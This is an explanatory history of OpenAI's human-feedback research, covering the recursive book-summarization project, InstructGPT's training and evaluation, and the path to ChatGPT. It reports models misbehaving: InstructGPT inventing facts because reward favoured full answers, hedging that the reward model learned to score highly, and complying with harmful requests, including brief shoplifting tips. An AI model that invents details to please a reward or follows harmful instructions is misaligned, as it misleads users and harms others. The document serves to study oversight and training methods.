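A passage from the middle of a novel is often unintelligible by itself because it may not explain who the characters are or why they are quarreling. The program therefore precedes each new text with as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as fit. For example, a model summarizing pages 5 and 6 also reads the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues tried supplying the earlier text itself, which contains more information, but the models had too little room for it and did worse.

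Every task in the tree therefore has the same form. The model receives earlier summaries and a text, and writes a summary of the text that follows on from the earlier ones. It makes little difference whether the text comes from the novel or from the model's own previous output. The team first trained separate models for the two lowest levels, then found that a single model worked better and used one for every level.

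### Training from the bottom up

The training closely followed the 2020 method and used many of the same labelers, who this time also wrote the example summaries for supervised fine-tuning. Each summary in the tree received its own reward, so a good final summary did not increase the rewards for the passage summaries beneath it.

Wu and colleagues first trained the model to summarize the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining them into one, and later they trained on the whole tree. They worked upward because the higher tasks summarize the output of the lower ones, and a labeler can't sensibly compare two summaries of a chapter if the text they condense is made up of bad summaries.

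This order also helped with a problem that comes from feeding a model its own output. The team used whichever model was best when they prepared the training data to write the texts for the higher levels. Further training changed the model's summaries, so at the higher levels it then received texts unlike those it had trained on. The team did not measure how much damage this did, but they found that more training on the lowest level improved people's ratings of the summaries one level up.

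The team listed some of their mistakes in an appendix. One was starting with passages that were too long. The reward model learned less well from 600-token passages than it had from Reddit posts, and with shorter ones the team might have found out much sooner whether the approach was working. They also tried starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy, and at one point the model developed a strong tendency to begin summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects". After that, they went back to starting every round from the latest supervised model.

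They had more success with summary length, which had complicated the 2020 results. They now instructed labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. With this change, length had no significant effect on judged quality, so the researchers did not need to correct for it.

### What the labelers judged

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of model-written summaries at every higher level. A labeler comparing two summaries of a whole novel therefore judged them against a few summaries of its parts, without consulting the novel. If one of those partial summaries contained a mistake, a final summary that repeated it counted as accurate.

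A reader of OpenAI's demonstration noticed a mistake of this kind. In the model's final summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play he buys it to kill himself, and he tells the poison to "go with me / To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee". Out of context, the line could easily describe a plan to poison Juliet. The reader suspected that the model had misread this snippet and could not correct the mistake in later rounds because it did not have the play to refer to.

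Wu and colleagues had considered a design that would have dealt better with such mistakes. Labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries to save time and checking the original whenever something looked confusing or contradictory. At the top of the tree, they would be judging how well the summary described the whole book, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The team found this appealing but did not try it, because their models could read so little at once and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

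In the early stages, labelers usually worked through a book's opening passages in order, so they remembered things the model had never seen. The researchers also counted this as a mistake, because the labelers and the model were doing slightly different tasks.

The project's chapter summaries saved people time when they evaluated a summary of the whole book, as OpenAI noted in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the post that announced the work. But during training, labelers judged individual steps. Those judgments could show whether the book summary was good only if good steps add up to a good summary, which nobody could determine by looking at one step at a time.

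### Fifty times cheaper

Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting each data point would take over 50 times as long with whole books as with tasks in the tree. A labeler needed 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it, while writing a summary for one task in the tree took 10 to 15 minutes, including the reading. Labelers produced about 100,000 example summaries and comparisons during the project. The researchers estimated that in the same time, labelers could have written summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

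Another way to cut the cost was to have one person read a book once and write several summaries of it, but contractors found it difficult to make the summaries different from one another. Study guides such as SparkNotes offer ready-made summaries, but typically for only a few hundred well-known books.

In a 2021 online discussion of the paper, somebody writing as a member of the project said the main point from an alignment perspective was that the amount of human data needed does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows with its logarithm. The logarithm comes from the depth of the tree of summaries. If each round shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, a book ten times as long needs only one or two more rounds. The model has to write far more summaries, but the task in the added rounds is the same as before, so people don't have to teach it a new skill.

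In the experiment, models trained only on the opening passages of each book (about one-twentieth of an average book) and the single summary that combines them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree. The skill learned on a small part of the tree therefore carried over to the rest. The final summaries of longer books may still be worse, because their contents pass through more rounds of summarizing.

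### Ratings from people who had read the books

To judge the summaries, the researchers needed people to read whole books, which their method otherwise avoids. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, a website for readers, because GPT-3's training data did not include them. OpenAI's public demonstration was a much weaker test because it used out-of-copyright works that the model had already seen during pretraining.

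Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. The team tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and had each model summarize every book three times, with the text split in different places each time. Changing the splits alone made a significant difference to the result.

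Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is about six summaries. OpenAI described 6 as similar to the average rating of the human-written summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the labelers'. Training with human feedback clearly beat supervised fine-tuning alone for the 175-billion-parameter model, but the gain was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter model.

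Summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* show what human feedback improved. The best summary from the larger policy covers his election, the economic crisis, the health care law and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The best from the supervised model begins with his student days and digresses to a woman called Laura with breast cancer, without explaining who she is. For the novel *Dear Edward*, a supervised summary picked at random scored 1. It repeats one sentence about the boy who survived a plane crash until it reaches the length limit. A summary from the policy scored 6, but Wu and colleagues had selected that one for its score.

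Even that summary may contain a mistake. In it, Edward learns from a letter by a man called Mark that Mark has left him $7.3 million. In the labeler's summary, Mark is a passenger on the plane that crashed, and Edward gets the money through Mark's brother. The raters gave the model's summary 6 out of 7 for accuracy.

The team made the task harder by choosing fiction. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and five of those six were among the seven whose model-written summaries had the highest average ratings.

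Even with new books, the model sometimes presented knowledge from pretraining as part of the plot. One of the 40 books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and a labeler noticed that the model had included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. In a separate check, the team changed the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, including the villain Voldemort, but the model still wrote "Voldemort" when it came to the phrase "you-know-who".

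### Results on two public datasets

Wu and colleagues also compared their models with other researchers' systems on BookSum, a dataset of books with human-written summaries. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, the 175-billion-parameter models beat the previous best systems by three to four points. On the version that counts single words, the better of the two scored 43.2, against 39.5 for Google's T5 after training on BookSum. The 175-billion-parameter models came close to an "oracle" that uses the human summary to pick the best-matching sentences from the book. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts by meaning, they scored about 0.18, against 0.06 for T5 and 0.08 for the oracle.

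The team claimed the best results so far on the BookSum dataset, but these are weaker evidence than the labelers' ratings. The 2020 experiment had already given the team good reason to distrust ROUGE. The model with 6 billion parameters was only comparable to earlier systems on ROUGE, so much of the larger model's lead on that metric may come from its size. The team also couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the BookSum material in pretraining, though the summary trees they inspected seemed to follow the books rather than remembered summaries.

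NarrativeQA tests whether a summary contains enough to answer questions about a book or film script. The team gave its summaries to a separate question-answering model that did not see the original text. The model's answers scored about 21 on ROUGE, well above several earlier systems but below the best one, which scored 32. OpenAI amended its announcement after learning of prior work with better results. The researchers also found that GPT-3 could beat the best published scores on almost every measure without reading the book or a summary. It had evidently learned about many of the books in pretraining, so a good score on this dataset does not necessarily mean that a system understood the text it was given.

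For both datasets, the researchers joined the summaries from the level just below the top and submitted the result. The final summaries were much shorter than those in BookSum and scored worse on NarrativeQA, at about 18. The published scores therefore measure how well the model condensed the parts of a book, but not how well it performed the last and hardest step.

### Comparisons against written examples

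The Reddit experiment had not settled whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing good examples. In 2021 the team tested this by having the same trained labelers do both jobs. To save time, the team used only the 6-billion-parameter model and the opening passages of each book.

They fine-tuned one model on all of the human-written summaries they had collected for these passages, one on half and one on a quarter. They then trained the quarter and half models further with reinforcement learning, collecting about as many comparisons for each as it had examples. A policy trained on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as a supervised model trained on 10,000 examples. But a policy trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons was significantly better than a supervised model trained on 20,000 examples.

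Comparisons were also more than three times as fast to collect as written summaries. A labeler took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to write a summary of it. Comparing two summaries took about 1.5 minutes after the reading. The team saved more time by having labelers make all three possible comparisons among three summaries of the same passage, which cut the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison. At these speeds, 20,000 written summaries take about 2,170 hours of work, while the 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons that produced the better model take about 1,380.

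This result is striking because a comparison, which is a choice between two summaries, gives at most one bit of information, while a written summary could contain thousands. A likely explanation is that a model that already writes passable summaries learns little from another example, while a comparison of two of its own summaries bears directly on the faults it still has. Human-written examples remain necessary at the start, because each of these policies began as a supervised model. Much of the time saved came from reading each passage only once, so the saving would be smaller on tasks where labelers can't reuse their reading.

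The team also tried a richer kind of feedback, in which labelers highlighted the words where a summary was inaccurate, incoherent or missing something important. Training the reward model on these highlights before training it on comparisons did not improve it, although the researchers called the attempt very exploratory. The experiment did not test Nostalgebraist's idea, which was to train the policy itself on such highlights.

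These findings strengthened the case for RLHF on any task that labelers can judge quickly, whether or not task decomposition proved useful. They apply to passages of about a page and a half, which a person can read in full, and the team did not repeat the comparison on whole books.

### How the summaries failed

Final summaries scored significantly lower than any of the individual steps. Mistakes accumulate from one level to the next, and labelers who compare each step only with its own input cannot correct the mistakes already in that input. If one statement in ten became wrong at each of four levels and was never repaired, about a third of the statements in the final summary would be wrong, even though labelers would have found 90% accurate at each level.

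Confusion between characters was the most frequent and serious fault that labelers reported. In the model's summary of the novel *In an Instant*, which scored 2, a girl called Mo dies in a road accident in the first paragraph but watches her mother at a wedding in the last. In the labeler's summary, the girl who dies is Finn, whose ghost watches over her family and friends, and Mo is her best friend, who survives. The model probably merged the two girls because many passages do not name the ghost who narrates the story.

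In a simpler case, a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the wider chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. The model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, so it reported that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A person given the same text might have made the same mistake. The error comes from the way the program divides the book, so better training on isolated passages would not reliably remove it.

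Wu and colleagues thought this kind of decomposition could be fundamentally limiting because it assumes that people or models can complete each part separately. A detail near the start of a mystery may matter only because of the ending, but the model has already left it out by the time it gets there. A love or resentment may grow over dozens of moments, each too minor for a chapter summary, and so be missing from the book's summary even though it is a main theme. Labelers also noticed that the model struggled with flashbacks and gave too much space to the early parts of books. Many of its summaries read as a list of events rather than a story.

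Training on the whole tree produced no improvement over training on the opening passages and their combined summary, although more training at the top of the tree could in theory have taught the model to write a more coherent account. The last of the 175-billion-parameter models trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had already decided to report their main results from the earlier model before they evaluated the models on the 40 books.

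The researchers had several possible explanations but could not confirm any. They had not tuned the largest models much because tuning them was expensive. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks used passages from books, although summarizing passages is most of the work of summarizing a whole book. The researchers also could not rule out a programming error or bad luck in a single training run.

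Another of their explanations, which matters more for oversight, is that labelers agreed less often about which output was better when they found the input summaries less coherent. The project depended on models helping people judge, and here poor summaries made people's judgments less reliable. A developer who moves up the tree before the lower levels work well therefore gets noisier training data where people have the least access to the original text.

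Because the summaries form a tree, a person who finds a suspicious statement in the final summary can trace it down through the lower summaries to a particular passage in the book. A model that summarized the whole book directly would produce no intermediate summaries to check.

One result also suggested that a better way of splitting the task would help. The researchers took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and added each one to the instructions at every step of the tree, so that the model looked for relevant information. By their own count, 29 of the questions could be answered correctly from the final output, compared with 10 from an ordinary summary. However, the model had to work through the entire book again for each question.

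### Alignment research or better summaries?

In the 2021 online discussion, one reader wrote that the work seemed less interesting as alignment research than as a way to make models more capable, and had assumed that greater capability was the motive. A commenter writing as a member of the project replied that this was a first experiment, meant mainly to try out recursive oversight, in which models help people supervise other models. The commenter added that, in hindsight, the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task.

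The reply gave the example of a character who appears in the second chapter of a book but is not mentioned in the summary of the first. The model could ask who this person is and get an answer from another copy that has read the first chapter. The fixed program used in 2021 did not allow such questions, so the model could not recover anything an early summary had left out.

The writer also conceded that the method would produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books directly, but defended it as a way to handle tasks whose results people cannot check themselves. If developers can't break such a task into parts that people can judge, they have to train on whatever they can measure at the end. For a plan too complicated for anyone to judge beforehand, that means measuring whether it brought a high reward when the system carried it out. The writer expected this to lead back to the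 familiar safety problems of training on a proxy. The writer also thought that most concrete proposals for overseeing powerful models depended on some form of recursive oversight, which made it useful to learn early how errors spread through such a system.

The published record supports this account of the motive. Wu and colleagues presented the project as a test of scalable oversight from the first page, and OpenAI's announcement called it "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". A spokesperson told the news site VentureBeat that OpenAI had no plans to make the model publicly available, according to *OpenAI's Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A developer in the thread thought the basic method of summarizing sections and then summarizing the summaries was simple, and already had something similar running with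 GPT-3. So the part of the project with the most obvious commercial use was easy to reproduce without human feedback.

In the reply, the writer conceded a good deal to the skeptical reader about how useful the experiment was for alignment, whatever its motive. The writer acknowledged that getting a model that reads 2,048 tokens to handle a novel is mostly a matter of capability, and that a better test of oversight would use texts as long as the model can manage. Such tests were also difficult at the time because models were worse than people at most things, so researchers had no systems that outperformed their supervisors to practice on.

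The reader accepted the connection to oversight but thought the real problem would be more like summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages shuffled. A book comes in chapters that mostly follow one another, so a program can divide it without understanding the text. An AI system's plans may have no such order, and then someone has to work out how to divide them before anyone can judge the parts.

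## From summaries to general instructions: the InstructGPT experiment

In January 2021, eight months before the book paper came out, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. Developers could use it through the company's API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets their software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. This first version had learned only by supervised fine-tuning on labelers' examples. OpenAI's alignment team then collected the requests people typed into it and used them to train stronger models with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported the results and called the models InstructGPT.

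GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued a request instead of answering it. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, gives the example of a request for a short explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, starting with one about the theory of gravity. People who knew this wrote prompts that looked like unfinished documents. To get names for a baby boy, they might type a heading, list Alfred and Theo, and leave the third line blank.

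### The 2020 method with new tasks

Ouyang and colleagues kept most of the method from the Reddit experiment, including the reward model, PPO, the KL penalty and close work with labelers. They weakened the KL penalty, lowering β from 0.05 in 2020 to 0.02. People rated the outputs poorly when the team removed the penalty or made it a hundred times stronger.

The tasks were much more varied. The inputs were now prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on their prompts. Among the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% were requests for writing such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were general questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. Chat made up 8.4% and summarization only 4.2%.

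Nobody had left a free TL;DR for requests like these, so labelers had to write the example answers. At first they also had to write the requests, because customers rarely sent instructions to a model that couldn't follow them. The training data came in three sets:

| Training set | Labelers' prompts | Customers' prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
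| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row overstates the variety of the labelers' prompts, because the team built several training examples from a single instruction by pairing it with different sample questions and answers.

Labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which produced more data per prompt they read. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from roughly ten times as many comparisons as there were prompts. Many of these pairs share outputs. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular outputs instead of what people liked about them. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

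The team trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, because larger reward models were unstable in training and took more compute to run.

### Limiting lost abilities

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", and it worried them because developers might prefer an unaligned model that scored higher. Their remedy was to keep some of GPT-3's original training going during reinforcement learning. To the usual reward and KL penalty they added the term

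γ E_{x ∼ D_pretrain} [ log π^RL_φ(x) ],

where D_pretrain is the text GPT-3 learned from, π^RL_φ(x) is the probability that the policy gives to a passage x of that text, and γ sets the weight of the term. The policy now gained by predicting ordinary web text well in addition to pleasing the reward model. The team used eight pretraining passages for each output the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. Unless they specified otherwise, "InstructGPT" meant a model trained this way.

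The remedy worked well on some tests. On SQuADv2, a set of reading comprehension questions, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 when its prompt included a few solved examples. The policy scored 52.0 when trained without the extra term and 69.9 when trained with it. On translation from French, GPT-3 scored 39.9, and the policy scored 26.6 without the term and 36.8 with it. The term helped much less on DROP, which requires some arithmetic on facts from a passage, when the prompt contained no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, and the policy scored 13.1 without the term and 15.2 with it. The supervised model scored 15.8, so most of the loss probably occurred before reinforcement learning began.

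Labelers' preferences barely changed when the team added the term. On the smallest model, making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger did not restore the lost abilities and greatly lowered the reward.

### How much reinforcement learning added to imitation

The main test used prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Labelers compared the models' outputs, and labelers' preferences gave the largest InstructGPT a clear lead over four other systems and over its own supervised counterpart, all with 175 billion parameters:

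| Compared with InstructGPT | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing worked examples | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labelers' examples | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. The prompt with worked examples came from a competition in which two authors each spent an hour looking for wording that made GPT-3 follow instructions, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

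The comparison with the supervised model comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, and both sides of the later dispute rely on it. Labelers preferred the full method to imitation alone almost three times out of four. Imitation was also a considerable improvement on plain GPT-3, and the formula that converts reward scores into preferences allows a rough comparison of the two gains. The full method's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points, and its 73.4% win rate over the supervised model to a lead of 1.02 points. If leads add up, the supervised model was about 0.72 points ahead of GPT-3, and labelers would have preferred it to GPT-3 around 67% of the time. On this estimate, reinforcement learning accounts for a little under 60% of the total gain and imitation for the rest.

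By the same calculation, GPT-3 with a good prompt is 0.84 points ahead of plain GPT-3 and slightly ahead of the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues ranked the supervised model higher, and the intervals are wide enough for either order. A customer who already knew how to write a good prompt may therefore have gained little from imitation, but would still have gained a lot from reinforcement learning.

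The 73.4% doesn't measure the effect of the algorithm alone, partly because the policy drew on more human work than the supervised model did. As in 2020, labelers did extra work for the policy, this time ranking outputs for another 33,000 prompts. The team had compared the two uses of labelers' time only in the book project, where a mixture of examples and comparisons worked best.

The supervised model and the policy were also trained on different mixes of prompts. Only about one in nine of the supervised model's training prompts came from customers, compared with four in five of the reward model's and all of those used in reinforcement learning. The test prompts also came from customers, so some of the policy's advantage could have come from practising on the right kind of request. Training the supervised model on thousands more answers to customers' prompts might have reduced that advantage.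 Length may also have played a role. Labelers' example answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, so the supervised model had learned from mostly brief answers. Stiennon and colleagues had estimated what labelers would choose at equal lengths, but Ouyang and colleagues did not.

The weak results for FLAN and T0 suggest that the kind of training data matters, not just the amount. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and compared the resulting models with the supervised model, which had learned from under 13,000 examples resembling customers' requests, without reinforcement learning. The T0 model won 26.8% of these comparisons and the FLAN model 29.8% (both ±2). Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the tasks in the collections. Academic tasks tend to have answers that a computer can score, as in classification and question answering. Those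 two uses made up about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The result that attracted the most attention was that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues plotted how often each model's outputs beat those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, with 95% intervals. The smaller model did better than GPT-3 on this measure, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They gave no percentage for the comparison between the two.

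The test prompts favored InstructGPT because people had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

An early outside reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, predicted that the work would be "a big deal" and argued that even people interested only in capabilities should pay attention, because a model with about 100 times fewer parameters performed equally well. The post also asked researchers to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data. The 73.4% figure does not separate the two.

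The large GPT-3 still did better on some tests, so "equal performance" is too strong. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the sensible ending to a short description, the small InstructGPT got 56% right when it saw solved examples first, and the large model got 79%. The large model also did much better on DROP, scoring 35.3 to the small model's 23.9. Fine-tuning had made the small model do what people asked without giving it the large one's knowledge, and on everyday requests labelers valued following instructions more.

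OpenAI offered a similar interpretation in its announcement, writing that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Its reason was that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into pretraining. On this account, most of what InstructGPT could do came from GPT-3, which complicates crediting RLHF with the quality of later chatbots.

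### The cost

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, each of which is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.1% as much, and training the full InstructGPT model took 60, about 1.6%. These figures exclude the earlier experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues wrote that those runs and the data collection also cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

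OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* reports that the project used about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Divided among about 40 labelers, that is 500 hours each, or around three months of full-time work.

From these numbers Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of requests their customers made. They presented this as good news for alignment, because companies will use a cheap technique. The conclusion was also useful to a company that cared only about its product, as critics of the research later emphasized.

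### Truthfulness and toxicity

The team also checked whether the models were more truthful and less harmful. The announcement gives figures for each stage of training, combined across the three model sizes. The figures for "made-up facts" come from tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
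|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Outputs suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT made things up much less often than GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT's rate as 21%, which makes the gap with the supervised model wider. They did not test why, but their labeling instructions may explain it. While collecting the training data, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what they really cared about. A reward model trained on the earlier judgments would favor a full, useful answer even if it contained an invented detail. The supervised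 model may also have invented less because it had learned to give short answers.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions written to draw out popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though they also called the gains "small but significant". The whole improvement came from the reinforcement learning stage. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The researchers thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the improvement.

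Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction it was given. The team gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and used an automatic tool to score how toxic the continuations were. When told to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.196 and the largest GPT-3 model 0.233. With no instruction, the two scored about the same. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions more closely: when told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

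The team had made no attempt to teach the models to refuse. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested targeting quiet corners, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 was less dangerous only because it responded with other questions, including how to get away with murder, instead of answering.

### Mistakes that labelers had taught

InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It also had trouble with requests that set several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

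InstructGPT's third common fault was hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then discussed the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, the labelers had rewarded answers that hedged, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly. The 2019 models had learned to copy in much the same way. This time the fault was mild, and the researchers noticed it because the right answer was obvious.

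The models did somewhat better than expected on requests unlike their training data. InstructGPT could often answer questions about computer code and write in other languages, although over 96% of its training data was in English. It wrote a story in French about a time-traveling frog, but when asked for the same story in Swedish it wrote mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues considered this generalization important because people cannot supervise a model on every task. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurred.

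### The case for testing alignment on a product

Alignment research had until then relied on theory, toy problems and public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues argued that researchers should also work on systems with real customers. Researchers who improve current models quickly find out which techniques work, while those who think only about future systems cannot test their ideas. Working on large commercial models also forces them to keep up with progress in machine learning. Companies will adopt a technique only if it is cheap and reduces the model's abilities only slightly, and a developer can learn whether it meets these conditions only by trying to deploy it.

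The InstructGPT paper also described RLHF as a component of several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people, including amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, and cited the book project as an early step toward such supervision. It argued that improving RLHF on ordinary requests would therefore help with supervising those systems too. OpenAI later described its API as a source of feedback from "tasks that our customers are willing to pay money for", and hoped the results would lead users to expect safer deployed models.

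Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of this approach is that it does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Their procedure also left out much of what people already found hard to judge. They generally told labelers to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked and prompts whose purpose was very unclear. These rules were sensible for getting clean data, but they removed many of the cases that scalable oversight is about. Customers' requests tested whether RLHF worked on a wide range of tasks that labelers could check. The book project, despite its flaws, remained the team's test of what to do when labelers couldn't check the work.

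### The new default

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default language models in its API. They had been available in a trial version for more than a year, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* described the trial as a pilot with selected customers. The company published its 68-page paper the same day, according to AIwire (2022). OpenAI said the change of default models was the first time it had applied its alignment research, which it had pursued for several years, to its product. It named the 2017 experiment, the Reddit experiment and the book project as earlier work.

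OpenAI wrote that the models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe", still invented facts, and could be easier to misuse because they obeyed instructions. It said it would keep reviewing customers' applications, filtering content and monitoring for abuse. In a footnote, it added that the models in the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback but with a "slightly different training method" that it would describe later. Customers were therefore not using exactly the models that labelers had judged in the paper.

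### Labelers are not customers

Contractors made the judgments behind every preference rate in the paper. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and chose about 40 using a test of how well they recognized sensitive content and how closely they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Most of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35 and came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), about as often as the researchers had agreed with each other over Reddit summaries. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

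The team addressed one objection to the 2020 experiment, that the people who judged the final models had also trained them. It hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The team also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, so they had learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But the second group came from the same two hiring sources, and all the labelers worked from OpenAI's idea of a good answer.

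None of this measures the models' commercial value. Labelers had to guess what customers wanted from their prompts, and could not see how customers planned to use the output. They also compared outputs with one another rather than judging whether a model was good enough to pay for, so a customer could agree that InstructGPT's answer was better and still find it useless. The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, and the team used only prompts from the Playground, not from finished products.

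OpenAI later wrote that its customers, on average, already preferred InstructGPT to its pretrained models. This comes closer to showing commercial value than a labeler's ranking does. But the pretrained models had received no fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show how much customers valued reinforcement learning over the imitation-only version that some of them had been using since January 2021.

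## How the method reached ChatGPT, according to papers and participants

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, ten months after it made InstructGPT the default in its API. Two kinds of evidence connect the chatbot to the summarization research. The papers OpenAI's researchers published between 2019 and 2022 record who worked on what, which methods they reused and whom they thanked. Participants have also described the history, though mostly after ChatGPT made it controversial.

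### Christiano's account

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* covers the early years in the most detail. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered testing the method on judgments generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. The result was the experiment with simulated robots and Atari games.

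Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017. By Christiano's account, Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to do this. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, so the team had to build much of its own software for working with these models. It finished its first RLHF project, which produced the "smart copiers", in 2019.

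Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. He describes the 2020 Reddit paper as a follow-up that polished the 2019 result until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some members of the team then began applying the method in production. Ryan Lowe ultimately led this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. The team also began to study simple settings in which people needed AI systems to solve subtasks, which became the book project. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research, and Jan Leike replaced him.

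OpenAI's release dates fit this account. Customers got the first instruction-following version of GPT-3 in January 2021, four months after the Reddit paper came out, so the production work had probably begun while Christiano was still in charge. But OpenAI only later added the reward model and reinforcement learning, the parts the Reddit experiment had improved.

"Production-ready" is also a stronger claim than Stiennon and colleagues made in the 2020 paper. They listed the time and cost of producing their final models as a limitation. They also recommended studying the models' potential harms thoroughly before deploying them in user-facing applications, since many Reddit posts contain offensive material. Christiano may have meant only that the training had become reliable, because labelers now agreed with researchers and the policy no longer learned to copy. Lowe's group still had to make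 the method work on thousands of kinds of request and stop it from damaging the model's other abilities.

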